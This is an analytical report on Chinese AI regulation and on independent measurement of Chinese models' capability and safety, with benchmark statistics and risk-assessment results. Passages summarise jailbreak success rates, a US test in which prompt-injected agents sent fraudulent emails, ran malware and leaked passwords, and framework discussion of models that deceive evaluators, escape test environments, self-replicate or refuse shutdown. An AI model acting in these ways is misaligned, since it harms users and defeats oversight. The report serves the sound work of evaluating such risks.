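The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The omission looks deliberate. The standard is based on a technical document from February 2024, which contained an instruction for developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The draft standard published three months later dropped this instruction, as Bit Wise noticed, and the final list of risks does not restore it.

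A few of the broader categories might catch a dangerous answer, such as bomb-making instructions, which would presumably count as promoting terrorism or endangering people's health. But examiners would be judging whether the answer contained prohibited content. A proper test of dangerous capability requires expert judges, long tasks, and usually a model that doesn't simply refuse.

The question sets are also a fairly undemanding test. Bit Wise points out that the draft did not require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving. The final standard does tell companies to watch for malicious inputs and check their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

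Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, acknowledged in September 2026 that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. The state radio broadcaster CNR reported his remarks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). They are unusually good evidence because Wang's institution had little to gain from the admission.

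The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected the officials' own tests to focus on content too. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that content was still regulators' main concern in the summer of 2026, well ahead of catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Human rights groups object to this priority. Human Rights in China (HRIC), a campaign group, argues that technical standards now treat departures from the Communist Party's account of events as a security risk, so companies suppress them before anyone can read them.

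### Binding rules and guidance from 2026

China added several rules and guidelines in 2026, and English-language coverage often runs them together. Only some of them create duties.

| Document | Date | Force | What it asks of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics review measures | Issued 2 April 2026 | Binding | Set up a committee to review AI projects before they start |
| Rules on human-like chatbots | In force 15 July 2026 | Binding | Protect users of emotional companions; report on security if the service is large |
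| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published 14 September 2026 | Guidance | Manage a wide range of risks, including loss of control |

The ethics measures, issued by the industry ministry and nine other bodies, could be the most important for advanced AI because they apply to research projects as well as finished services. They require companies, universities and institutes to have an ethics committee, and certain high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the safety organisation Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. An earlier draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit". How much the reviews achieve will depend on standards that haven't been written yet, such as how to assess a risk and who is qualified to do it. A committee's records might show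 whether ByteDance considered weapons risks before it trained a model, but outsiders have no obvious way to obtain them.

The chatbot rules cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction, with exceptions for tools such as tutors and office assistants. They ban virtual partners for minors, require a parent's consent for children under 14, and oblige companies to step in when a user appears to be in danger. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that a platform whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users must also send a security assessment to its local cyberspace office.

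ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent responded by closing the feature that let users create chatbots with their own personalities. ByteDance's platform alone had hosted more than 8 million of these chatbots by May 2024. Binding rules can evidently change what the companies offer quickly, but these rules gave researchers little to read, because the assessments go to officials and the companies no longer offer the feature that would have required an assessment.

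Framework 3.0 is the document that deals most directly with loss of control. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It covers models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and the committee asks developers to check safety during training. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports that it also discusses models that refused to shut down and sorts risks into five levels. The framework also covers threats to the state's ideology and foreign export controls that cut off supplies.

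Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance and does not give independent evaluators a legal right to examine a model during training. According to NDTV, the framework's first version, from September 2024, already described an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control. The national standard that followed in April 2025 did not include this scenario.

The strongest reason to take the framework seriously is that guidance in China sometimes becomes a standard and then a condition of approval. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that version 2.0 was not binding but might show which technical standards, and possibly regulations, were coming. An official involved with version 3.0 told CNR that it combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In June 2026 China's cabinet had also called for better rules on AI testing and certification,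 which Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets as preparation for controlling model releases. For now, companies can cite the framework without having tested anything, but it will have had a real effect on them if TC260 writes a test for deceptive behaviour with a pass mark and a requirement to report the score.

### CAICT's tests of 15 coding models

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, or CAICT, is a research institute under the industry ministry. It has tested AI models since 2024 and has published much more about the results than the Cyberspace Administration has about its own tests.

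In July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 open models that write code. Nine were Qwen models from Alibaba, four came from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable" (its best grade), three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. Most of the published results do not name the model, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

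CAICT's totals imply that at least five of the nine Qwen models were rated medium or high risk, because only four of the 15 models did better than medium. The totals do not show whether either of the high-risk models was Alibaba's.

The tests themselves were serious, and they covered a danger that the national standard leaves out. AI Safety in China gives the main figures:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
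| Could people without expertise get working attack code? | Yes, in 32.7% of attempts |
| Could the code do real harm without any changes? | Yes, for 9.5% of outputs |
| Did models refuse when testers used advanced tricks? | Less than 40% of the time |
| Did models refuse to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes? | 53.7% of the time |

These figures are averages for groups of models, so each average could mask one very weak model or describe the whole group fairly well. They would not help a company choose between two Qwen models. All 15 models are open, so an outside team could run similar tests and publish the results by model name. The team could also test newer versions to see whether they have improved, since the ones CAICT tested are now well over a year old.

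Other CAICT results are harder to interpret. The institute reported that the rate of harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. It did not name the model, and Ding's summary does not give the starting rate. The rate could have risen from 1% to 3%, or from 20% to 60%, which would be far more serious. In a separate test of how often models make things up, all 15 models had error rates above 10%, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

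CAICT has paid some attention to loss of control. Its first tests, in April 2024, included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. But its November 2025 report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The report does not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. *AI Safety in China* called this omission surprising because CAICT's president had earlier described these risks as important. The CAICT report also observes that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign tests look more at frontier risks.

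CAICT invited companies to enter their models for tests in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. The categories include coding models, AI on smartphones and security tools built on agents. A certificate would be some evidence in a model's favour, but the lack of one would be very little evidence against it, because companies choose whether to enter. Readers of the results should first check whether CAICT names the models that did badly.

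### Is oversight enough if the public cannot see it?

People who think well of the Chinese system can point to powers that many regulators elsewhere would like to have. Officials use a chatbot before the public does, can send it back for more training and can demand to see the data behind it. They also act on their powers, and ASPI reports that the Shanghai cyberspace office has shut down 14,000 personalised chatbots. On this view, a Western company that publishes a long safety report but answers to nobody before launch may be under weaker control than Tencent.

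Some of the secrecy also makes sense. If the regulator published Tencent's blocked keywords, users would quickly find ways around them, and if it published the test questions, developers could train their models to pass.

Outsiders cannot tell a strict inspection from a lax one if they see only the names of services that passed. There are reasons to suspect that some inspections are lax. Companies run the tests in the national standard themselves, and an anonymous Chinese tech worker quoted by Bit Wise says that they can hide unsuitable training data from officials. City governments that pay for each filing have an interest in seeing filings succeed, although they do not approve them. Regulators may also lack expertise. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing advanced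 models often have no authority over them, while those with authority lack the skills. CAICT and the Cyberspace Administration seem to fit that description, since CAICT found two high-risk coding models but the Cyberspace Administration decides which services can launch.

Both sides are partly right, because the evidence differs from one risk to another. Officials probably do oversee political content. It comes first according to the lawyers, the national standard and the regulators' own statements, and outsiders can check the results by asking a chatbot about forbidden subjects. There is no public sign that officials require any test for biological weapons risks or loss of control before launch, though they may run some in secret.

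The regulator could publish much more without helping people evade the rules. For each service, it could give the model version that officials tested, the date of the latest assessment, the pass rate for each of the five groups of risks and the name of any outside tester. CAICT could name the models it has already rated, perhaps after giving their developers a few months to fix the problems. Alibaba published a white paper in February 2024 on how it controls the content its models produce, and it could add the scores from its own assessment of Qwen4-Max to the next one without waiting for the regulator or CAICT.

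## Measuring capability from outside

Chinese officials mainly check chatbots for forbidden content, so official approval is not evidence that a model writes good code or reasons well. Outsiders can judge ability from the scores that companies publish for their own models, or from the much smaller number of scores that independent testers have measured.

Most independent results come from a few organisations. Artificial Analysis, a private company, runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results of nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI, a research group, combines test results into its own index and uses it to track the capability gap between countries. Vals AI tests models on practical work, and Arena ranks them by visitors' votes. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has evaluated DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but a search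 found no CAISI evaluation of a platform company's flagship model.

### Which flagships have independent results

| Company | Newest flagship | What the developer reports | Independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Seed 2.1 Pro, June 2026 | Top score on GDPval, a test of professional work | None found |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | Better at coding than Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Arena, web pages: 9th, 1752 points |
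| Tencent | Hy4, November 2026 | Ahead of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on every task | Vals AI: 13th of 33, 59.35%; Arena, web pages: 26th, 1650 points |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, November 2026 | Second among open-source models on one leaderboard | None found |

The Arena results are for 23–29 November 2026, as IT之家 reported them.

The gap between a company's claims and independent results is clearest for Tencent. In Tencent's own tests, Hy4 beat Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on every task, according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) reports that Vals AI ranked Hy4 below both models. These results can both be correct, since Tencent chose its own tasks. But a customer relying on Tencent's comparison would expect Hy4 to win on most kinds of work, and the Vals result is a good reason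 to doubt that. Tencent was more candid about closed models, acknowledging that Hy4 trails the best of them in areas including research-level mathematics and long coding projects.

Arena's ratings for building web pages support part of Alibaba's claim about Qwen4-Max's coding ability, which a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle covered at the model's launch. Qwen4-Max has 1752 points, 69 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means it should win about 60% of direct comparisons. Claude Fable 5.1 is not in the top ten, which fits the claim, but Arena may not list it in this category. Its successor, Fable 5.2, is first with 1822 points. The votes behind these ratings cover only web pages, while Alibaba's claim was about coding in general.

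ByteDance has independent results for some of its models, but a search found none for Seed 2.1 Pro, the most important one. Its image generator Seedream 5.5 ranked 11th on Arena in the same week, the best of any Chinese model. Seed2.0 ranked sixth on Arena's text leaderboard in February, according to ByteDance Seed. Artificial Analysis' *Doubao Seed Code* covers an older coding model and gives no index score. For Seed 2.1 Pro, the search found only ByteDance's own results, which include the GDPval score and a place in the leading group on Agents' Last Exam, as 杨 reported. Developers can pay to use this model, so an outside tester could test it at modest cost.

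An outside organisation may run the leaderboard Baidu cites, but a rank among open-source models does not show how ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview compares with closed models such as Qwen4-Max.

### Why two scores for one model can differ

Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max has fallen sharply in Artificial Analysis's index during 2026. It scored 57 on version 4.0 in May, according to LabIndex, and 46 in August, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. Artificial Analysis now gives it 29. The score probably fell because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index as models improve, so the same model scores lower on a newer version.

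Anyone collecting scores from news articles could easily make this mistake. Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 in August, while Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the upgraded September model 34 on version 5.0.2. A reader comparing the two scores might wrongly conclude that Alibaba's upgrade had made the model much worse. Scores can differ even between articles from the same month. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the August model 58, and the reason for the two-point difference is unclear. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, also points out that some totals on Artificial Analysis' pages are only estimates used until testing is finished.

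#### A different model behind a similar name

Hy4's score on the Vals index rose from 53.21% for the August preview to 59.35% for the finished model, and its score on command-line terminal tasks rose from 8.08% to 39.39%. Quoting the preview's terminal score as Hy4's therefore understates the current model's score by a factor of about five. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking also improved, from 32 for the preview to 40 for the final version on the index used at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026).

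Alibaba released the weights for the August version of Qwen3.8-Max, but Artificial Analysis lists the September version as proprietary. Someone who downloads the August weights may therefore be unable to reproduce results from the newer version on Alibaba's API.

Researchers testing an office product may not know whose model produced the work. Since 12 November, users of Doubao's work assistant have been able to choose models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, or let the software pick one, according to IT之家's *豆包工作接入 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash、Kimi K3.1 Pro 等第三方模型*. A test of that product should record which model was selected for each task.

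#### Reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts

Most new models do better with more time to reason. According to The Decoder, a preview of Qwen3-Max ranked above GPT-5-Chat on Arena in September 2025, but GPT-5-Chat was a version of GPT-5 with reasoning set to low. The ranking therefore did not show that Qwen3-Max beat GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

Agents can also score higher by taking more steps. Qwen3.8-Max scored 468 points higher than its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' own test of work tasks. It took 64 steps per task instead of 14 and read 15 times as much text, so some of the improvement may come from working longer on each task. The extra work also makes it slow. The September version takes about 43 minutes per task on the current index, while the median for comparable models is 12.

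Alibaba reported perfect scores for Qwen3-Max-Thinking on AIME 25 and HMMT, two sets of competition mathematics problems. The model could run code, and it worked on several solutions at once before choosing the best. If each attempt were independent, a model that solves a problem 60% of the time on one attempt would find at least one correct solution in four attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). It would get the full benefit only if it could always recognise a correct solution. Human contestants can neither run code nor submit the best of several attempts, so these scores are not comparable with theirs.

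#### Prompts and language

The wording of a question and the software around a model also affect the model's score, as Alibaba's two BrowseComp results for Qwen3.5 show. Language may matter too. HKU Business School's *LLM Reasoning* tested 36 Chinese and American models in Chinese in 2025. Doubao 1.5 Pro Thinking came first with 93, just ahead of GPT-5. The result is useful to Chinese-speaking users, but it does not show how much testing in Chinese helped Doubao. To measure that, a tester would need to give both models the same questions in Chinese and English.

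#### Leaked questions

If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers instead of working them out. A search found no proven case of this for the four companies' current flagships. But the risk is obvious for a test such as AIME 25, whose problems had been public for about seven months when Alibaba reported its perfect score. When ByteDance launched Seed 2.1, it argued in its own favour that Agents' Last Exam was too new for developers to have optimised their models for it. That argument is fair, but it gets weaker the longer the test is public. An outside tester can write new questions of similar difficulty and check whether the model does noticeably worse on them.

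### How large a difference has to be

Chance affects every score. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, or 70%. If the questions are a random sample of the kind the tester cares about, the standard error (the typical size of the error from chance) is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, about 6 points either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%.

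If someone tests another model of similar ability on a different 200 questions, chance affects both scores. The margin of error for the difference between them is √2 times the margin for one score, or about 9 points, so scores of 73% and 67% would not clearly show which model was better.

Giving both models the same 200 questions helps because neither can get an easier set by luck. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the lead. Only the questions on which they disagree do. The margin is approximately 1.96 times the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by 200. Here are two invented cases in which model A scores 73% and model B scores 67%:

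| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 130 | 110 |
| Only A right | 16 | 36 |
| Only B right | 4 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 30 |
| A's lead | 6 points | 6 points |
| 95% margin for the lead | 4.4 points | 7.6 points |

Model A's lead over the other model is clear if they disagree on only 20 questions, but not if they disagree on 60. Their percentage scores alone don't show how many questions they disagree on, so testers should publish each model's result for each question.

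Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes a blind comparison in which 163 of the company's own experts rated models on 203 engineering tasks. Hy4 preview scored 2.99 out of 4, Kimi K3 2.94 and GLM-5.3 2.92. The News International reported the result under the headline *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026). If each task gave one pair of marks for Hy4 preview and Kimi K3, the lead of 0.05 would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the difference between the two marks had a standard deviation below about 0.36 across tasks (0.05 × √203 ÷ 1.96). The difference between human judges' marks for two models probably varies more than that, so it is safest to treat the result as a tie.

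Arena publishes margins of error, which help readers judge small differences between scores. For building web pages, the September version of Qwen3.8-Max has 1673 points, plus or minus 6, and the August version has 1671, plus or minus 12. The two-point difference is well within its margin of error of about 13 points. Alibaba's extra training for coding therefore had no detectable effect in these votes, although it may have helped with other programming work.

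A larger test reduces only random error. If the questions were in the model's training data, even a thousand of them will give a precise but inaccurate estimate of its capability.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers often express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They find the earliest American model that matched a Chinese model's score and count the time between the two releases. Most estimates fall between three and eight months.

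| Source | Estimated lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Chinese models with the American frontier since 2023 |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average | The best open-weight models with the best closed ones since January 2026 |
| CAISI | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier in April 2026 |
| DeepSeek | About 3 to 6 months | Its own V4 with the best models |

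Epoch AI's comparison of countries, the longest record, shows no Chinese model at the frontier at any point since 2023. Epoch AI's four-month figure compares open models with closed ones regardless of country, so it is not evidence that China has nearly halved the gap.

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about how capable V4 is. DeepSeek considered it comparable to GPT-5.2, among other models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, about four months before V4, whereas CAISI's estimate implies that American models had reached V4's level by about August 2025. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, but CAISI did not build the model, and its estimate is closer to Epoch AI's long-run average.

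None of these figures is specific to a platform company, but the August results allow a rough estimate of Alibaba's lag. Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.8-Max level with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released at the end of May, so Alibaba was at least two months behind on that index. The lag was longer if another American model had reached the same level earlier, as Arena's general ranking suggests. Qwen3.8-Max and Opus 4.8 are practically tied there, with 1484 and 1482 points, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have just over 1500. Arena's voters also reward things other than ability, which may explain why Anthropic's newer model ranks below its older ones.

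Counting wins can make the gap between Chinese and US models look smaller than it is. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results. It was only about a point ahead on Artificial Analysis' index. A model can win 30 tests by tiny margins, and Moonshot chose which tests to publish. Kimi K3 beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12 tests.

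It is less clear whether the gap is growing. CFR suggests it may be, because American companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. If progress speeds up, a seven-month lag will also mean a larger difference in ability than it did in 2023.

### Do the companies have much stronger unreleased models?

Every estimate above depends on models that outsiders can use. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes a common worry in Washington that benchmarks miss some secret Chinese advantage. One version is that Chinese companies are holding back models much better than the ones they sell.

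A modest form of the claim is certainly true, since at any time a company is likely to have a next model that is somewhat better than its current one. Alibaba reported perfect mathematics scores for Qwen3-Max-Thinking while the model was still in training, and released the finished version four months later, in January 2026. Qwen3.7-Max appeared on Arena without its name about six days before Alibaba announced it in May.

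Outside tests can show only the minimum a company is capable of. Hy4's results prove that Tencent could build a model at least that good by November 2026, but they don't rule out a better unreleased one. Later releases provide a partial check. On the same version of the index, Alibaba's best score rose by 10 points between Qwen3.7-Max in May and Qwen3.8-Max in August. If Alibaba already had Qwen3.8-Max in May, its best unreleased model was then about 10 points ahead of its best public one. If it had something far better, it either released it after August or still hasn't released it.

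The best evidence against a large hidden lead comes from ByteDance's own leaders, who can see its unreleased models. Zhu Wenjia said on 5 December that ByteDance was still considerably behind the leading labs, 聯合新聞網 reported. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that he did not expect technical parity until 2029 or 2030, according to local media reports cited in City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*. He said Seed's pre-training data was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the top American labs. Executives may have reasons to sound modest, such as motivating staff or avoiding new export controls, but Zhang was speaking at an internal meeting, where exaggerating the company's weakness would be harder to get away with.

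ByteDance's products are consistent with what they said. In November, nearly five months after 2.1 Pro launched, ByteDance's work assistant still offered it as the company's strongest model, and ByteDance added competitors' models beside it. A company with a much better model ready to sell would have little reason to do that, unless the model was too expensive to run.

Qian argues that China is mainly short of advanced chips and memory, which a company would need in large quantities to train a much stronger model. Qian also argues that people often mistake Chinese plans for achievements. Readers could easily make this mistake with TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026), which reports plans for a very large model but is not evidence that ByteDance has trained one or that such a model would outperform smaller ones.

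On this evidence, the platform companies probably have unreleased models a few months ahead of their public ones, but not far enough ahead to reverse the ranking. American companies also hold back models, so a strong secret model at Alibaba would not by itself show that China had caught up.

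## Measuring safety from outside

Independent testers have measured the capability of several of the platform companies' newest models but have published much less about safety, and the companies publish little themselves. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers, including all four platform companies. It found published safety results for 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm counted only specific results for a named model, so a general statement like Alibaba's about Qwen4-Max's safety training would not have qualified. It gave no comparable figure for American companies.

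Some safety tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. Others measure how often the model or its filters refuse to help. Testers also look for signs that developers could lose control of a model, such as deceiving its users or copying itself to another computer without permission.

### How a refusal test works

A good refusal test includes harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise a useless model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology test of this kind built at SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous topics and 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but could be misused.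 The model should answer the other 144, which are harmless or only sound risky.

Each model therefore gets two scores, one for refusing the requests it should refuse and one for answering the requests it should answer. A company can't improve both scores by making its model refuse more requests.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that researchers can run such tests on a platform company's model without the company's help. Beam's developer included Qwen3.8-Max among the 12 open models it used for comparison in its biological weapons tests, which include BioTIER. The developer is a competitor with an interest in the result, but others can repeat the comparison with the same weights.

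Scoring the answers is difficult. Three of the Beam tests count only an explicit statement of unwillingness as a refusal, so politely changing the subject doesn't count. Beam's developer has other AI models judge the quality of the answers separately. Small technical faults also affect the scores. When some models copied a dollar sign literally into their answers, the scoring software treated clear choices as missing.

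According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), safety tests translated from English miss risks that depend on Chinese language, culture and law. Newer Chinese tests include wording that users disguise in ways particular to Chinese. Researchers know little about whether automated judges interpret this wording correctly, and a judge that misreads a question may fail to recognize a dangerous answer.

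### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI, which writes the AI Safety in China newsletter, publishes the longest series of safety results that includes platform companies. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025. It tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad.

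In each area, Concordia gives a model a capability score and a safety score, then combines them into a risk index. The index is high for capable models with weak safeguards. As a simplified example, suppose the index were the capability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests the model answers. A model that scores 80 on capability and answers 10% of harmful requests would get 8. A weaker model that scores 50 and answers 40% would get 20, so it would count as the greater risk. Concordia's actual calculation may weigh the two scores differently.

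In the first report, the highest risk index of any model had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe, so they made up most of the models with the worst combinations of capability and safety scores.

The risk indices of Alibaba's Qwen family rose early and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan family showed a steep rise in biological risk. Tencent's rise may reflect more capable models rather than weaker safeguards. In the simplified version above, a model whose capability score went from 50 to 75 while it kept answering 40% of harmful requests would see its index rise from 20 to 30. That explanation would fit the wider pattern for reasoning models, but users would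 face the higher risk whatever the cause. Tencent has since released Hy3 and Hy4. The 2025 finding doesn't show that they have the same problem, but it is a reason to test them for it.

Safeguards were poor across the industry. On one test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Concordia also used a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100, so Qwen and Hunyuan did not.

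Concordia's findings have changed since then. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

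The severalfold rise is far larger than the increases of 17% to 50% in the first report, but the figures may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis' index showed that a model's score can change a lot when the tests change, and version 2.0 may have had a similar effect. The threshold is a more visible change, because Concordia's main findings in 2025 compared models with one another and, on a few biology tests, with human experts. The August headline does not name the models that crossed the threshold, so it is not evidence about Qwen or Hunyuan in particular.

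It is also unclear whether the platform covers Doubao. Concordia's main findings from 2025 mention Qwen and Hunyuan but not Doubao or Ernie. Either could be among the 15 developers' models without having produced a notable result. If the exact model name is missing from the platform's full results, anyone assessing ByteDance can treat Doubao as untested there.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk assessments

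Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, does cover Doubao's underlying models in its work. The laboratory developed its risk management approach with Concordia AI, so the two organizations' results are based on some of the same ideas about which dangers matter.

Its first assessment, from 2025, covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, AI research without human control, self-replication and collusion between agents. The laboratory set two thresholds. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model needs stronger protections and a more limited release. Crossing a "red line" means the risk is intolerable and the developer should suspend the model's development or release. None of the models tested in 2025 crossed a red line.

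Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the assessment in February. Version 1.5 covers 13 models, five of them from platform companies:

- ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 and Seed-OSS-36B
- Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model
- Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B

Baidu has none. The new tests also leave out biological and chemical risks, the area where the companies' own documents are weakest.

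For cyberattacks, the laboratory gave each model hacking software and placed it in 32 isolated environments. In the simplest, the model had to exploit one known flaw in one computer. Harder environments either had several computers, including some with no flaw, or required the model to break into one computer to reach the next. In the last three, an up-to-date firewall protected the target. Each model had up to five attempts at each task. The single-computer and firewall tasks each count for 20% of the overall score, and the other two groups count for 30% each.

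| Model | One computer (17 tasks) | Several computers (7) | Chain of computers (5) | Behind a firewall (3) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |

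Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 came third and fourth among the ten scored models, just ahead of Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Hunyuan-A13B is not in this table, so the assessment has no cyberattack score for Tencent.

The difference between Qwen3-Max and Doubao is too small to matter. It comes entirely from the chained tasks, where each task is worth 0.2, and amounts to a third of one task.

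The two ByteDance models differ much more. Against a single computer, Seed-OSS did almost as well as Doubao Seed 1.8, solving five tasks to Doubao's six. Against several computers, it scored about a fifth as much as Doubao. A researcher who used the open model, Seed-OSS, as a stand-in for Doubao would have underestimated Doubao most in these more realistic settings.

The laboratory's tables are a better guide than its commentary, which contradicts them twice. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table shows one success in three for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax M2.1. They also call Seed-OSS the worst performer, although Kimi K2 and Grok 4 have lower scores. Neither contradiction affects the scores of Qwen3-Max or Doubao, but if the commentary is right about the firewalls, those two models were closer to the best American models than the table indicates.

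Liu and colleagues' assessment also found that newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones, and that 1% to 5% bad training data was enough to make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. The second finding matters for open models such as Qwen, which other companies often retrain with their own data. Tests of Alibaba's original weights would not reveal problems introduced by retraining.

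The laboratory tested models available by the end of January 2026. ByteDance replaced Seed 1.8 with Seed2.0 about two weeks later and has since moved to 2.1, so even the best outside evidence about Doubao's dangerous capabilities is two versions out of date.

### Government tests

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the best-known safety test of a Chinese company's models, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

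CAISI also tested agents by hiding malicious instructions in material they had to read for an ordinary task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

The US government had an interest in the outcome. In the announcement, the commerce secretary used the results to argue that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That is a reason to check the details, but only extreme bias in choosing the tests would produce a gap between 94% and 8%. A bigger limitation is that DeepSeek has replaced all three models.

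In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two newer Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, NDTV reported. The institute also got past DeepSeek's safeguards against cyber misuse with very little persistence, according to ASPI, so DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 does not seem to have been specific to one set of American tests.

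A search found no government safety test of a Qwen or Seed model. DeepSeek's results do not apply to them, because each company trains its own models and decides how much effort to put into safeguards.

### Private trackers and what they cover

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety results for individual models and keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models, 54 of which had been measured for safeguards against help with biological weapons. It is unclear whether any of the 78 comes from a platform company.

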